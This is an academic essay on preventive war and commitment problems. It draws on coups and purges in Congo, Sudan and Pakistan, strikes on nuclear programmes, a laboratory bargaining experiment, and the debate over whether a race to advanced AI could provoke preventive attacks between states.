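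Kabarebe flew out the next day, but much of his network stayed behind. On 2 August the best brigade in the Congolese army, which was loyal to him, rebelled in the east. Kabarebe used four civilian planes to land troops near the Atlantic coast, almost 2,000 kilometres away, and nearly captured Kinshasa. Angolan and Zimbabwean forces saved Kabila's government, but the war drew in nine governments and killed millions of people, mostly through disease and hunger.

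The extract does not establish whether Kabarebe was planning a coup. Kabila had reason to fear one either way, because he would have struggled to tell whether a partner who commanded loyal troops was plotting against him. Verhoeven and Roessler stress in *When Comrades Go to War* that the victors had built no institutions that could settle their disputes or divide the gains.

The example could explain Kabila's decision to exclude his partner if he believed the rumours. The partner was strong, with a brigade inside the country and the Rwandan army behind it, so exclusion was likely to bring a dangerous war. In the example, a ruler facing a strong rival prefers exclusion only once the coup risk exceeds 55 percent. A president who expected an ally to shoot down his plane could easily have put the risk higher. Kabila may also have underestimated how fast the Rwandans could return.

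A more ordinary explanation is that the two governments' interests had diverged. International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reported that year that Kabila's efforts to free himself from his sponsors threatened the security and economic interests of Rwanda and Uganda. Rwanda might therefore have fought any Congolese president who let insurgents use his territory. This explains the high stakes, but not why the two sides failed to agree on border security after months of discussion. Mutual fear of a first strike better explains that failure, as well as Kabila's haste and secrecy. However, Kabarebe could retreat to a state with its own army, which few purged factions can do.

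### Rivals too strong to exclude

Some rulers of weak states share power for long periods despite the trap. Roessler and Ohls's *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* (2018) argues that stable power sharing requires both the ruling group and its rival to be strong enough to threaten to retake the capital if the other shuts them out. In this account, the ruler accepts the risk of a coup because excluding a strong rival could lead to a civil war, which would be worse. The rival is less likely to attempt a coup because the group it overthrew could return to power.

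The same numbers can also illustrate the second half of this argument. Suppose that the rival has a 30 percent share and that a failed coup would leave it with nothing. If the coup succeeds, the rival becomes the ruler and faces the same choice about the group it has overthrown. If that group is weak, the new ruler can exclude it and expect 0.694, so a coup is worth attempting with any chance of success above 43 percent. If the group is strong, excluding it is worth only 0.316, so the rival would need a 95 percent chance of success to prefer a coup to its current share.

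But the new ruler could also share power with the group it overthrew. Sharing would be worth 0.525 to the new ruler, so a coup would make sense if its chance of success were above 57 percent. Two strong groups might therefore keep overthrowing each other without either permanently excluding the other.

Roessler treats Benin and Ghana as examples of self-enforcing power sharing. According to *Philip Roessler* (2018), a blog review of his book, both countries had a series of coups and counter-coups after independence, but neither excluded any ethnic group permanently or on a large scale. Both are also fairly small and divided between regional blocs, which makes it easier for more than one group to threaten the capital. Such power sharing may prevent civil war without producing a stable government.

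Roessler and Ohls support their argument with statistical evidence and cases, mainly from sub-Saharan Africa. Their theory is hard to test because a group's strength depends partly on past politics. A group that has held army posts for decades will be better able to retake the capital than one that rulers have always kept out of the army. Settlement patterns and population are better measures, since rulers cannot change them quickly, but they are weaker evidence of who has weapons. The strength that protects a rival's share of power can also help it overthrow the ruler. Paine (2024) calls this the threat-enhancing effect in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*.

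A larger study, *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, covers 137 states between 1946 and 2013 and argues that leaders form bigger coalitions when they are less certain where threats will come from. Theories based on a security dilemma, like Roessler's, predict that they form smaller ones. The disagreement is mostly about what rulers choose, because both approaches allow that sharing power can reduce the risk of rebellion while the risk of a coup remains. Roessler and Ohls can explain part of the difference. A ruler who does not know which groups could reach the capital may prefer to include several of them, while one who knows that a particular partner is building a network in the army may prefer to purge that partner.

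### Beyond weak states

Roessler developed the argument for states whose governments have little reach outside the capital. Some reviewers think it applies more widely, but its two halves do not apply equally well elsewhere. Allies who jointly control soldiers or police may fear each other in any state where no court can restrain them. Paine mentions Syria under the Assad family, where rulers feared that anyone outside a narrow circle might use a central position to seize power.

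The second half depends on whether an excluded group has somewhere to organise. A government that can watch the whole country through its own officials does not need the rival's network to learn about a rebellion, and it may be able to stop one before it starts. If the probability of rebellion in the first version of the example fell from 0.6 to 0.1, exclusion would be worth 0.949 to the ruler. The ruler would then exclude the rival even with no risk of a coup, because sharing could never be worth more than 0.70.

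A stronger state can therefore remove the trap without making the rival any safer. Where the state is weak, the threat of civil war gives the ruler some reason to keep a rival in the government. If an effective police force makes rebellion hopeless, the rival's place depends on some other restraint, such as voters who would punish the ruler for a purge or an army that would refuse to carry it out.

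## How often expected shifts lead to strikes

We cannot tell how often an expected shift in power leads to a strike by looking only at cases in which someone acted, such as Sparta's vote for war, Bashir's state of emergency and Kabila's midnight broadcast. Those cases leave out every shift that the declining side allowed to happen. Levy notes that historians' accounts show preventive reasoning, "better now than later", behind many decisions for war, but these too are cases in which someone acted.

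### Wars between states

The obvious test is to check whether rivals attacked states that were about to grow stronger more often than other states. This is difficult because the theory is about leaders' expectations, and the historical record mostly shows what happened. A successful preventive war stops the target from growing stronger, so the cases that fit the theory best may show no growth.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They looked at pairs of states and found that when one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

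This supports the theory, and the measure is good because the models are also about changes in the chance of winning. But it does not confirm Powell's inefficiency condition, which predicts unavoidable fighting only above a threshold. According to Monteiro and Debs, large and rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare, so most shifts in a broad sample of states are probably well below that threshold.

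An expected shift in power can make war more likely and still leave it very unlikely. If two rivals have a 1 in 500 chance of going to war in a given year, and an expected shift triples it, they will still have a more than 99 percent chance of staying at peace that year.

The study's main weakness is that it uses the researchers' forecasts rather than the leaders' own. A government may fear a rival's rise that no statistical model would predict, or fail to notice one that the model predicts. Forecasts based on past data also tend to miss secret weapons programmes and allies about to change sides, which are among the most likely causes of a large, sudden shift.

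### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state's first nuclear weapon causes a large shift in power that rivals can often see coming. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes these and some later cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Governments attacked four of the programmes he names and only considered attacking six others.

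| Programme | Attacked by | Only considered by |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; the United States, 1991, 1993 and (with Britain) 1998 | |
| Iran | Iraq, several times from 1984 | |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | |
| Israel | | Egypt, 1967 |
| China | | The United States, early 1960s |
| South Africa | | The Soviet Union, 1970s |
| Pakistan | | India, 1982–87 |
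| India | | Pakistan, 1984 |
| North Korea | | South Korea, 1991; the United States, 1994 |

A few governments also considered or attempted attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main reactor in 1991 but missed.

Most of the attacks took place during wars that started for other reasons. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. These attacks show that governments will hit a nuclear programme when already fighting its owner, but not that they would have started a war over it. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

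Fuhrmann and Kreps' statistical analysis found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking one, if they had previously fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, and if the two had different foreign policy interests. The coefficient on past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Another team later obtained the same coefficient from the original data and code.

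Fearon's and Powell's models do not include regime type or past wars, so a shift of a given size has the same effect whoever is rising. But they assume that the two sides already dispute something valuable. When Britain was building its first bomb, it had no dispute with the United States that the bomb could have helped it win, and an American attack was unthinkable. Past wars are a rough sign that such a dispute exists. The effect of autocracy is harder to reconcile with the models, but it may arise because rivals expect an autocrat to make greater use of new strength.

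Events in Iran have since tested these findings. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli or American attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because neither country had a history of open war with Iran and partly because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. Israel and Iran then attacked each other directly twice in 2024, which gave them a history of violent conflict. In June 2025 first Israel and then the United States bombed the facilities despite their dispersal.

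A more doubtful finding is that neither the risk of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seems to hold states back. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that one reason was a fear that "the international community would condemn us". In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning. These risks may matter mainly in the final decision, after a government has considered an attack seriously enough for the case to be included in the data.

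The list of cases also depends on what governments have revealed. Historians have read many American documents about China, but other governments may have made plans that are still secret.

### Wars the United States decided against

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew their monopoly would not last. The United States looked like a declining power in Fearon's sense. Some Americans called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, before and after the first Soviet test in August 1949.

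A policy paper prepared for President Truman in April 1950 rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that American bombs would not force the Soviets to surrender, that their forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. Eisenhower also decided against one, despite the doubts in his 1953 letter.

Powell's condition can explain this restraint if the war would have been destructive enough to outweigh the coming shift. The first American argument also undermines the model's assumption that the winner keeps everything for good. The United States could have destroyed Soviet cities and still faced a hostile state that would rebuild.

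The model has no separate term for the moral argument. Repugnance could be counted as another cost of war, but raising d until the model predicts peace is a method that could explain any decision. The model is informative only if d is estimated from what officials believed at the time, and the 1950 paper provides some evidence of those beliefs.

The lack of a US strike on China is harder to explain this way, because attacking a few facilities looks like a much smaller undertaking than a war with the Soviet Union. President Kennedy took the idea seriously. Fuhrmann reports that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

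A raid of this kind also resolves less than a war, because it may only delay the shift in power. A brief from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that attacks can drive a weapons programme underground, and critics of such attacks argue that they may strengthen the target's determination.

Suppose again that side 1 is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, δ is 0.95, and the two sides split the surplus from peace evenly, but a full war would now destroy half the prize. Side 2 gets 0.60 a year before the rise and 0.45 a year after it, so accepting the rise is worth 9.15 to side 2, compared with 7.00 for a full war.

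Suppose side 2 can carry out a raid that causes it no losses unless it leads to full war. If a successful raid would permanently prevent the rise, it is worth 12.00 to side 2, which would accept up to a 57 percent risk of war. If a successful raid would only delay the rise by three years, it is worth 9.56, and side 2 would accept at most a 16 percent risk.

The model can therefore explain why the United States did not attack China's nuclear program in 1964 by assuming only that a raid would have delayed the program by a few years and carried a moderate chance of a larger war. Fuhrmann confirms that officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. They also disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would behave more aggressively, but a State Department study in 1964 concluded that Chinese weapons would not change the balance enough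 to justify great risks. The study's view prevailed under President Johnson. If Kennedy had lived and ordered an attack, the model could have explained that too, by assuming a larger Δ.

### A longer future in the laboratory

Historical evidence on patience is particularly weak, but an experimenter can control patience. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model into a game, which 72 students played in six sessions of 12.

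The players met in anonymous pairs. In each period, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and player B accepted or rejected the proposal. If B rejected it, each player lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 afterwards. After each period, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a probability of 0.7 in half of the sessions and 0.3 in the other half. This probability corresponds to δ.

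Fearon's condition for preventive war, δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², gives opposite predictions for the two versions. When the chance of continuing, δ, is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should reject every offer. When δ is 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so B should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

Each player faced the other 11 in the session once, then faced them all again. In the second round, B rejected 63 percent of first-period offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). For offers of 0.70 or more, which should matter most according to the theory, the rates were 61 and 35 percent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

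The players had to learn this behaviour. Rejection rates in the first round were 54 and 55 percent, although a gap had already appeared for high offers. Tingley also ran the long version with students in a game theory course. Those who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer than those who played before it, but the difference was within the margin of error.

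The results fit the direction of the theory better than its exact predictions. B should have rejected every offer when the future was long, but accepted more than a third of them. When the future was short, B should have accepted every offer but rejected about half, partly because A's second-round offers averaged only 0.63, below the minimum B should have accepted. But B also rejected about a third of the high offers in the short game, and something other than a commitment problem probably explains many of these rejections.

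McBride and Skaperdas (2009; final version 2014), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, also found that subjects became more willing to choose risky conflict as the future became more important. In their model, however, the fight itself changes the adversaries' future positions. A player who fights now may gain a lasting advantage, whereas a settlement leaves the rivalry in place. This is closer to Powell's case of costly deterrence than to a declining state facing a rising one. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn, for more than one reason, to fight more when the future matters more.

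Both experiments make the logic of the situation easy to see. Tingley's players knew the size and date of the shift, and a fight settled everything. They could not make promises, call in a third party or give up some of their future strength. Tingley suggested testing whether bargaining over power, as in Chadefaux's theory, would keep the peace. That test would be useful because real rivals would probably try such bargaining first.

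### When dictators purge

The usual view is that a ruler who expects a coup purges the army to prevent it. Sudduth (2016) reviews many studies that take this view in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*. According to one, rulers who perceive a high risk of a coup almost always divide their forces into organisations that check one another. Roessler's account of rulers who exclude dangerous allies belongs to the same tradition.

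However, a purge can provoke a coup. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours the army had taken over the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. A purge may be most dangerous for the rulers who most need one, those facing a strong, hostile army.

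Sudduth (2016) models this difficulty in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*. The ruler first decides how much to weaken the elite, meaning the officers and officials who could carry out a coup. The purge takes effect only later, so the elite can attempt a coup before it is weakened. If it does not, the ruler offers it a share of the benefits in the next period, and it either accepts or attempts a coup then.

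Suppose that a coup would succeed with probability 0.2 now and 0.5 later, once the elite has recovered from a temporary weakness. The ruler can purge just enough to keep the later probability at 0.2. The elite is then no worse off waiting than attempting a coup now, so it lets the purge happen. If a coup would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the ruler can later satisfy the elite with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the benefits instead of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. But if the elite's chance is already 0.5 and will not rise, any purge leaves it worse off than an immediate coup, so the ruler cannot purge it without giving it reason to attempt one.

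To test this, Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. These leaders purged people with access to armed force in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth did not count dismissals for incompetence or the punishment of officers who had resisted the leader's own coup as purges.

The theory predicts that leaders who have just taken power in a coup will purge more. Their success shows that enough armed men support them, so potential plotters expect little help for a while. In their first year, these leaders' odds of losing power to another coup were about a third of other leaders' odds, and their odds of carrying out a purge were three times as high. By the sixth year, their odds of losing power to a coup were about the same as other leaders', and their odds of carrying out a purge were 1.4 times as high.

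Sudduth also estimated each leader's risk of a coup from year to year. When the risk fell by one percentage point relative to what was normal for the country, the odds of a purge rose by about 11 percent in one version of the model and 8 percent in another. Leaders also dismissed more senior officers in safer years.

This last test adds less evidence than it seems to, because Sudduth estimated coup risk partly from how a leader had come to power and how long ago, so the leaders with low estimates are often the same new rulers. Purges might also be the reason new rulers face a low risk of coups, rather than a result of it. Sudduth checked this by including purges in the estimates of coup risk, and coup leaders still had a lower risk early in their rule. This weakens the objection, though a purge could still prevent coups that the ruler expected in later years.

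Another problem is that Sudduth measured danger by successful coups, but a new ruler who defeats several plots may still be terrified throughout. Leaders who had survived a failed coup had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge as leaders who had not. Fear could explain this, but so could Sudduth's argument, because defeating a plot discourages other plotters for a time.

On balance, the evidence fits preventive action better than preemptive action. Rulers acting preemptively would purge when a coup seemed imminent, but Sudduth finds more purges when the immediate danger is low and likely to grow. Even a ruler who fears a coup can wait until a purge is safer. A ruler in that position is like a declining state, as Bashir was when he moved against Turabi.

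However, Sudduth's model, unlike Powell's, does not end in a fight. The elite lets the purge happen, much as the weaker state in Fearon's model gives up territory piece by piece. Open conflict becomes likely when a ruler misjudges the timing, as Sharif did. Purged officers may also rebel later from outside the capital, a danger that Roessler describes but Sudduth's model leaves out.

Newer work examines which individuals rulers purge. Goldring and Matthews (2024), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied dictators who took power in regime-changing coups. They argue, with support from their data, that such dictators have more to gain from purging those who helped them seize power, because these allies have shown they are willing to overthrow a ruler. But dictators also have more to lose from purging elites who command armed force, because they need them against threats from outside the regime.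 This fits the coup–civil war trap and suggests that rulers may spare some of the allies they have most reason to fear.

### Bargains that leave no record

Data rarely show which rulers wanted to purge a general but did not dare. Baturo and Olar argue more broadly that researchers tend to overlook less dramatic measures in favour of those that are easy to observe. Politics among a dictator's allies is often mundane, and a ruler may remove a threat by giving a rival a comfortable post as an ambassador. The 2,880 leader-years without a purge in Sudduth's data therefore include leaders who faced no threat, leaders who were too afraid to act, and probably some who had made a deal.

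The same problem affects the evidence on states. Chadefaux points out that states set up demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to avoid being attacked. If a government drops a programme early enough, its rival never has to consider a strike. The deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe leaves even less of a record, because the programme never begins.

Omitting these cases causes two errors. Suppose there are 100 large potential shifts in power. In 50 of them, fear of an attack keeps the rising side from starting to arm. In 30, the two sides make a quiet deal. Another 15 lead to a crisis that ends without violence, and 5 lead to a strike. A researcher who knows only about the crises and the strikes will conclude that 25 percent of such shifts lead to a strike, when the true figure is 5 percent. The researcher will also underestimate how much preventive motives matter, because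 the threat of a strike changed the outcome in at least 80 cases.

North Korea almost became one of the missing cases. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop" its nuclear programme that year. Fuhrmann can list the episode because it became a public crisis before diplomats reached the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its programme. If they had reached the same terms two years earlier, the case might not appear on a list of strikes considered. The agreement collapsed in the early 2000s, and the United States again did not attack when North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

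## Advanced AI as an expected shift between states

When the United States considered striking North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994, both governments knew roughly what a bomb could do, but nobody knows this about advanced AI. Some people expect the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, to gain a lasting lead over other states. Others expect AI to change the balance between great powers slowly, or hardly at all. Leaders who expect AGI to bring a lasting lead, and expect a rival to build it first, have the same motive to attack as a declining state.

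Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined this danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. They built a framework of variables that shape preventive war, considered three scenarios, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study puts the odds of an attack highest when leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. The danger also increases if leaders expect the change to come fast and the first state's lead to last.

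These beliefs match parts of the older theory. Growth and military advantage determine the size of the shift, and its speed determines how much time the rising side has to compensate its rival. The rival has less reason to fight if the lead will disappear in a few years.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that has a monopoly but expects others to catch up is a declining state, as the United States was between 1945 and 1949. Powell's model also suggests that if AI let the state that had it fight with few losses, a much smaller expected decline could lead to war. A state trying to prevent a monopoly, by contrast, has to attack with the weapons it already has. Still, the American nuclear monopoly ended without a preventive strike, and Burdette and Demelash consider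 both risks low.

Other writers are much more worried. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that estimates of the risk vary widely, with work led by Burdette at the low extreme.

### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the original theory, doubts that AI will bring a shift worth fighting over, at least between nuclear-armed states. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

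Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its weapons make it too dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks this would remain true if AI gave an attacker a far larger economy or swarms of much better drones. He compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger one.

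Fearon does not use Powell's condition here, but it shows how much depends on whether AI could end this vulnerability. Suppose two equally strong nuclear powers divide a prize worth 1 each year, δ is 0.95, and a war now would destroy 60 percent of the prize every year afterward. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 a year from fighting.

If AI raised side 1's chance of winning to 0.95 but left war just as destructive, side 1 could secure 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 a year by force. It could credibly leave side 2 as much as 0.62, so the two sides could still reach a deal. But suppose AI also protected side 1 from retaliation, and a later war would destroy only 5 percent of the prize. Side 1 could then secure 0.90 a year, leaving side 2 at most 0.10. Even if side 2 received all of this year's prize as compensation, waiting would be worth only 2.85 to it, compared with 4.00 for fighting now. Side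 2 would therefore start a war now, even though the war would destroy most of the prize.

In this example, the danger comes more from one side escaping retaliation than from its better chance of winning. According to Fearon, a state could escape retaliation either by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 100 such targets and AI gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37 percent of the time. With a 99.9 percent chance against each target, at least one still survives almost one time in ten. A real attacker would not know these odds because, as Fearon points out, nobody can test such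 an attack under real conditions.

The defender can also make an attack harder by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random, or disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If an attacker disabled those systems anyway, the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. An opponent can build missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide small nuclear devices inside the defender's country. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Even if AI designed an excellent defence, people would still have to build the factories and train the forces, which would give rivals time to respond.

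These arguments are strong for a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal. They do not apply to states without nuclear weapons, and Fearon allows that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent. He also mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In an intense crisis, a small improvement in first-strike capability could make each side more afraid of the other.

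In Fearon's earlier account of preventive war, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. Showing that AI cannot make an invasion safe is therefore not quite enough to rule out a motive for preventive war. Fearon answers that nuclear-armed states can also resist coercion over their vital interests, by threatening to use nuclear weapons or by using a few of them. The declining side would then lose ground mainly on lesser issues, which would hardly justify risking a nuclear war.

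### When leaders expect more than AI can deliver

In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is or what it will do. The volume's editors contrast this with Fearon's account, arguing that even if a disarming first strike is technically unrealistic, the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could lead a government to attack.

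Now suppose in the same example that side 2 does not know whether AI will free side 1 from retaliation. If AI makes no difference to their relative power, the two sides keep splitting the prize evenly, and waiting is worth 10.00 to side 2. If AI does free side 1 from retaliation and they share the small remaining surplus evenly, waiting is worth only 1.88. War is still worth 4.00. Side 2 therefore goes to war if it puts the chance of such an advantage above 74 percent, even if that estimate is wrong.

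That is a lot of confidence to have about a technology that does not yet exist. Mueller also thinks leaders are usually averse to risks they know are large, and he points out that states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war. But desperate leaders sometimes accept terrible odds. He gives the example of Japan in 1941 and says it is plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

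Chinese leaders might also see no such danger. China could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them and try to put them to better use. An attack might then destroy research that China hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI projects closely, partly through espionage, so Chinese leaders' beliefs about them should be at least partly accurate. But it reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are wrong, their doubt might keep the peace until late in AI development and then disappear quickly.

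Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. But he admits that the American government has little influence over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors. A company that tells investors AGI will transform warfare may also increase fear abroad.

### Ambiguity, speed and mistaken strikes

States choose the shift in power that AI brings, since governments and companies decide how much to invest in it. They can also hide some of their progress. Rivals can estimate how much computing power a country has, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres use a great deal of energy. They have much more difficulty telling what a model inside a data centre can do, or whether its owner will use it for weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume,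 argue that inspectors who could answer these questions would also learn military and industrial secrets.

Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden weapons programmes therefore partly applies to AI. A rival that could detect a dangerous project in time might deter it by threatening to strike, but a rival that cannot may attack a project that poses no danger. The theory still needs two changes before it fits AI.

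Advanced AI differs from a nuclear weapons programme in two ways. First, nobody knows how large the shift in power will be. In 2003 Iraq's leaders at least knew that they had no nuclear weapons programme. A government that leads in AI may not know how powerful its next system will be, so it cannot reveal this to a worried rival even if it wants to. Second, AI has civilian uses, so a state that gives it up may lose new medicines and economic growth, whereas a state that gives up a secret bomb loses little of economic value. States are therefore harder to deter from building AI, and rivals can infer less about a state's intentions from the fact that it is building it.

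Both changes make mistaken strikes more likely. In the example, a side that puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 80 percent goes to war. If that estimate is right, one such war in five is fought to prevent an advantage that would never have arisen, but the share rises to four in five if the true chance is 20 percent and company announcements and worst-case thinking have inflated the estimate. Even an attacker with perfect information about every data centre could make this mistake.

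Political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of ambiguity is the main danger. In her chapter, she argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other during the long period before AGI arrives, when they know it may be coming but cannot tell how close a rival is. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. A faster race might be safer if governments could follow its progress through published evaluations and other visible signs. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders predict how an opponent would react to a threat.

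Kreps's argument works well for wars that begin through misunderstanding, but not for a commitment problem. In the example, a side that is 50 percent sure of a coming decisive advantage does not go to war. If it then learns the truth, it attacks in half of the cases, so more information has made war more likely. A side that is 80 percent sure attacks without further information, and learning the truth would prevent one in five of those wars. Clarity reliably favors peace only if AI will not give the leader a decisive advantage, so Kreps's argument depends on Fearon being at least roughly right.

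RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* likewise suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, sees the speed of change as a danger. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to build channels of communication. With AI, he argues, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A state that thinks its rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike before it has the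 full facts. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although the motive he describes is preventive.

Bargaining models partly support the claim that faster shifts are more dangerous. The rising side can offer concessions throughout a ten-year shift, but in a shift lasting a few months it has little time to make them before its rival loses the ability to fight. Inspectors would also have less time to settle doubts. However, a very fast shift may be over before the declining side notices it or agrees on a plan of attack. The most dangerous shift may therefore be one that is slow enough for the declining side to strike but too fast for the two sides to negotiate.

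In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects a slower change, with superintelligence emerging through many small steps and helping much more in some fields than in others. New discoveries will still need testing, and factories will still have to make new products. He therefore expects no single moment when one state can impose its will on everyone else, and he says neither American nor Chinese officials currently seem to expect one.

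Gradual change does not by itself remove the commitment problem, since Krainin showed that slow shifts can also lead to war. Mazarr's point about uneven gains is more reassuring, because if China gained in manufacturing while the United States gained in software, each would still have something to bargain with.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. It argues that no great power would wait for a rival to gain sole control of superintelligence. A rival that kept control could dominate every other state, and if it lost control, the AI itself might threaten them. Other states would therefore disable the project first, by secretly spoiling the training of its models or physically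 damaging its data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would try for a monopoly.

They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In Mazarr's summary, the wider strategy also includes limiting the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

In theory, such a threat can work, as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model when nothing is hidden. But for it to work, the rival must recognise a dangerous project in time and be able and willing to stop it. The builder must also believe that it will be left alone if it holds back.

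Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to act. Their third objection is that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could stop them from striking at all, so it has a reason to hurry.

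Their most serious objection is that the threat could cause the attacks it is meant to prevent. If no one knows when a project becomes dangerous, each side has to watch the other constantly and may attack on a false alarm. They say this could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The Cold War comparison is also misleading, in Mazarr's view. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the official response to a rival's progress.

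The threat of sabotage adds a first-strike motive to the preventive one. A leading state that expects sabotage can protect itself by destroying the hacking tools or missiles its rival would use. Mueller lists this as one possible defence and warns that it could lead to a major war. A rival that expects such a strike has to use those weapons early or risk losing them. In Powell's terms, the advantage of striking first (f) adds to the expected shift in power (Δ), so the two together may cause a fight that neither would cause alone.

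These objections partly conflict. If sabotage cannot stop an AI programme, states have little reason to attempt it or to fear it from a rival. The critics are most convincing about large physical attacks. Covert sabotage would take fewer resources and be easier to deny, so a state might try it even if it expected only a short delay.

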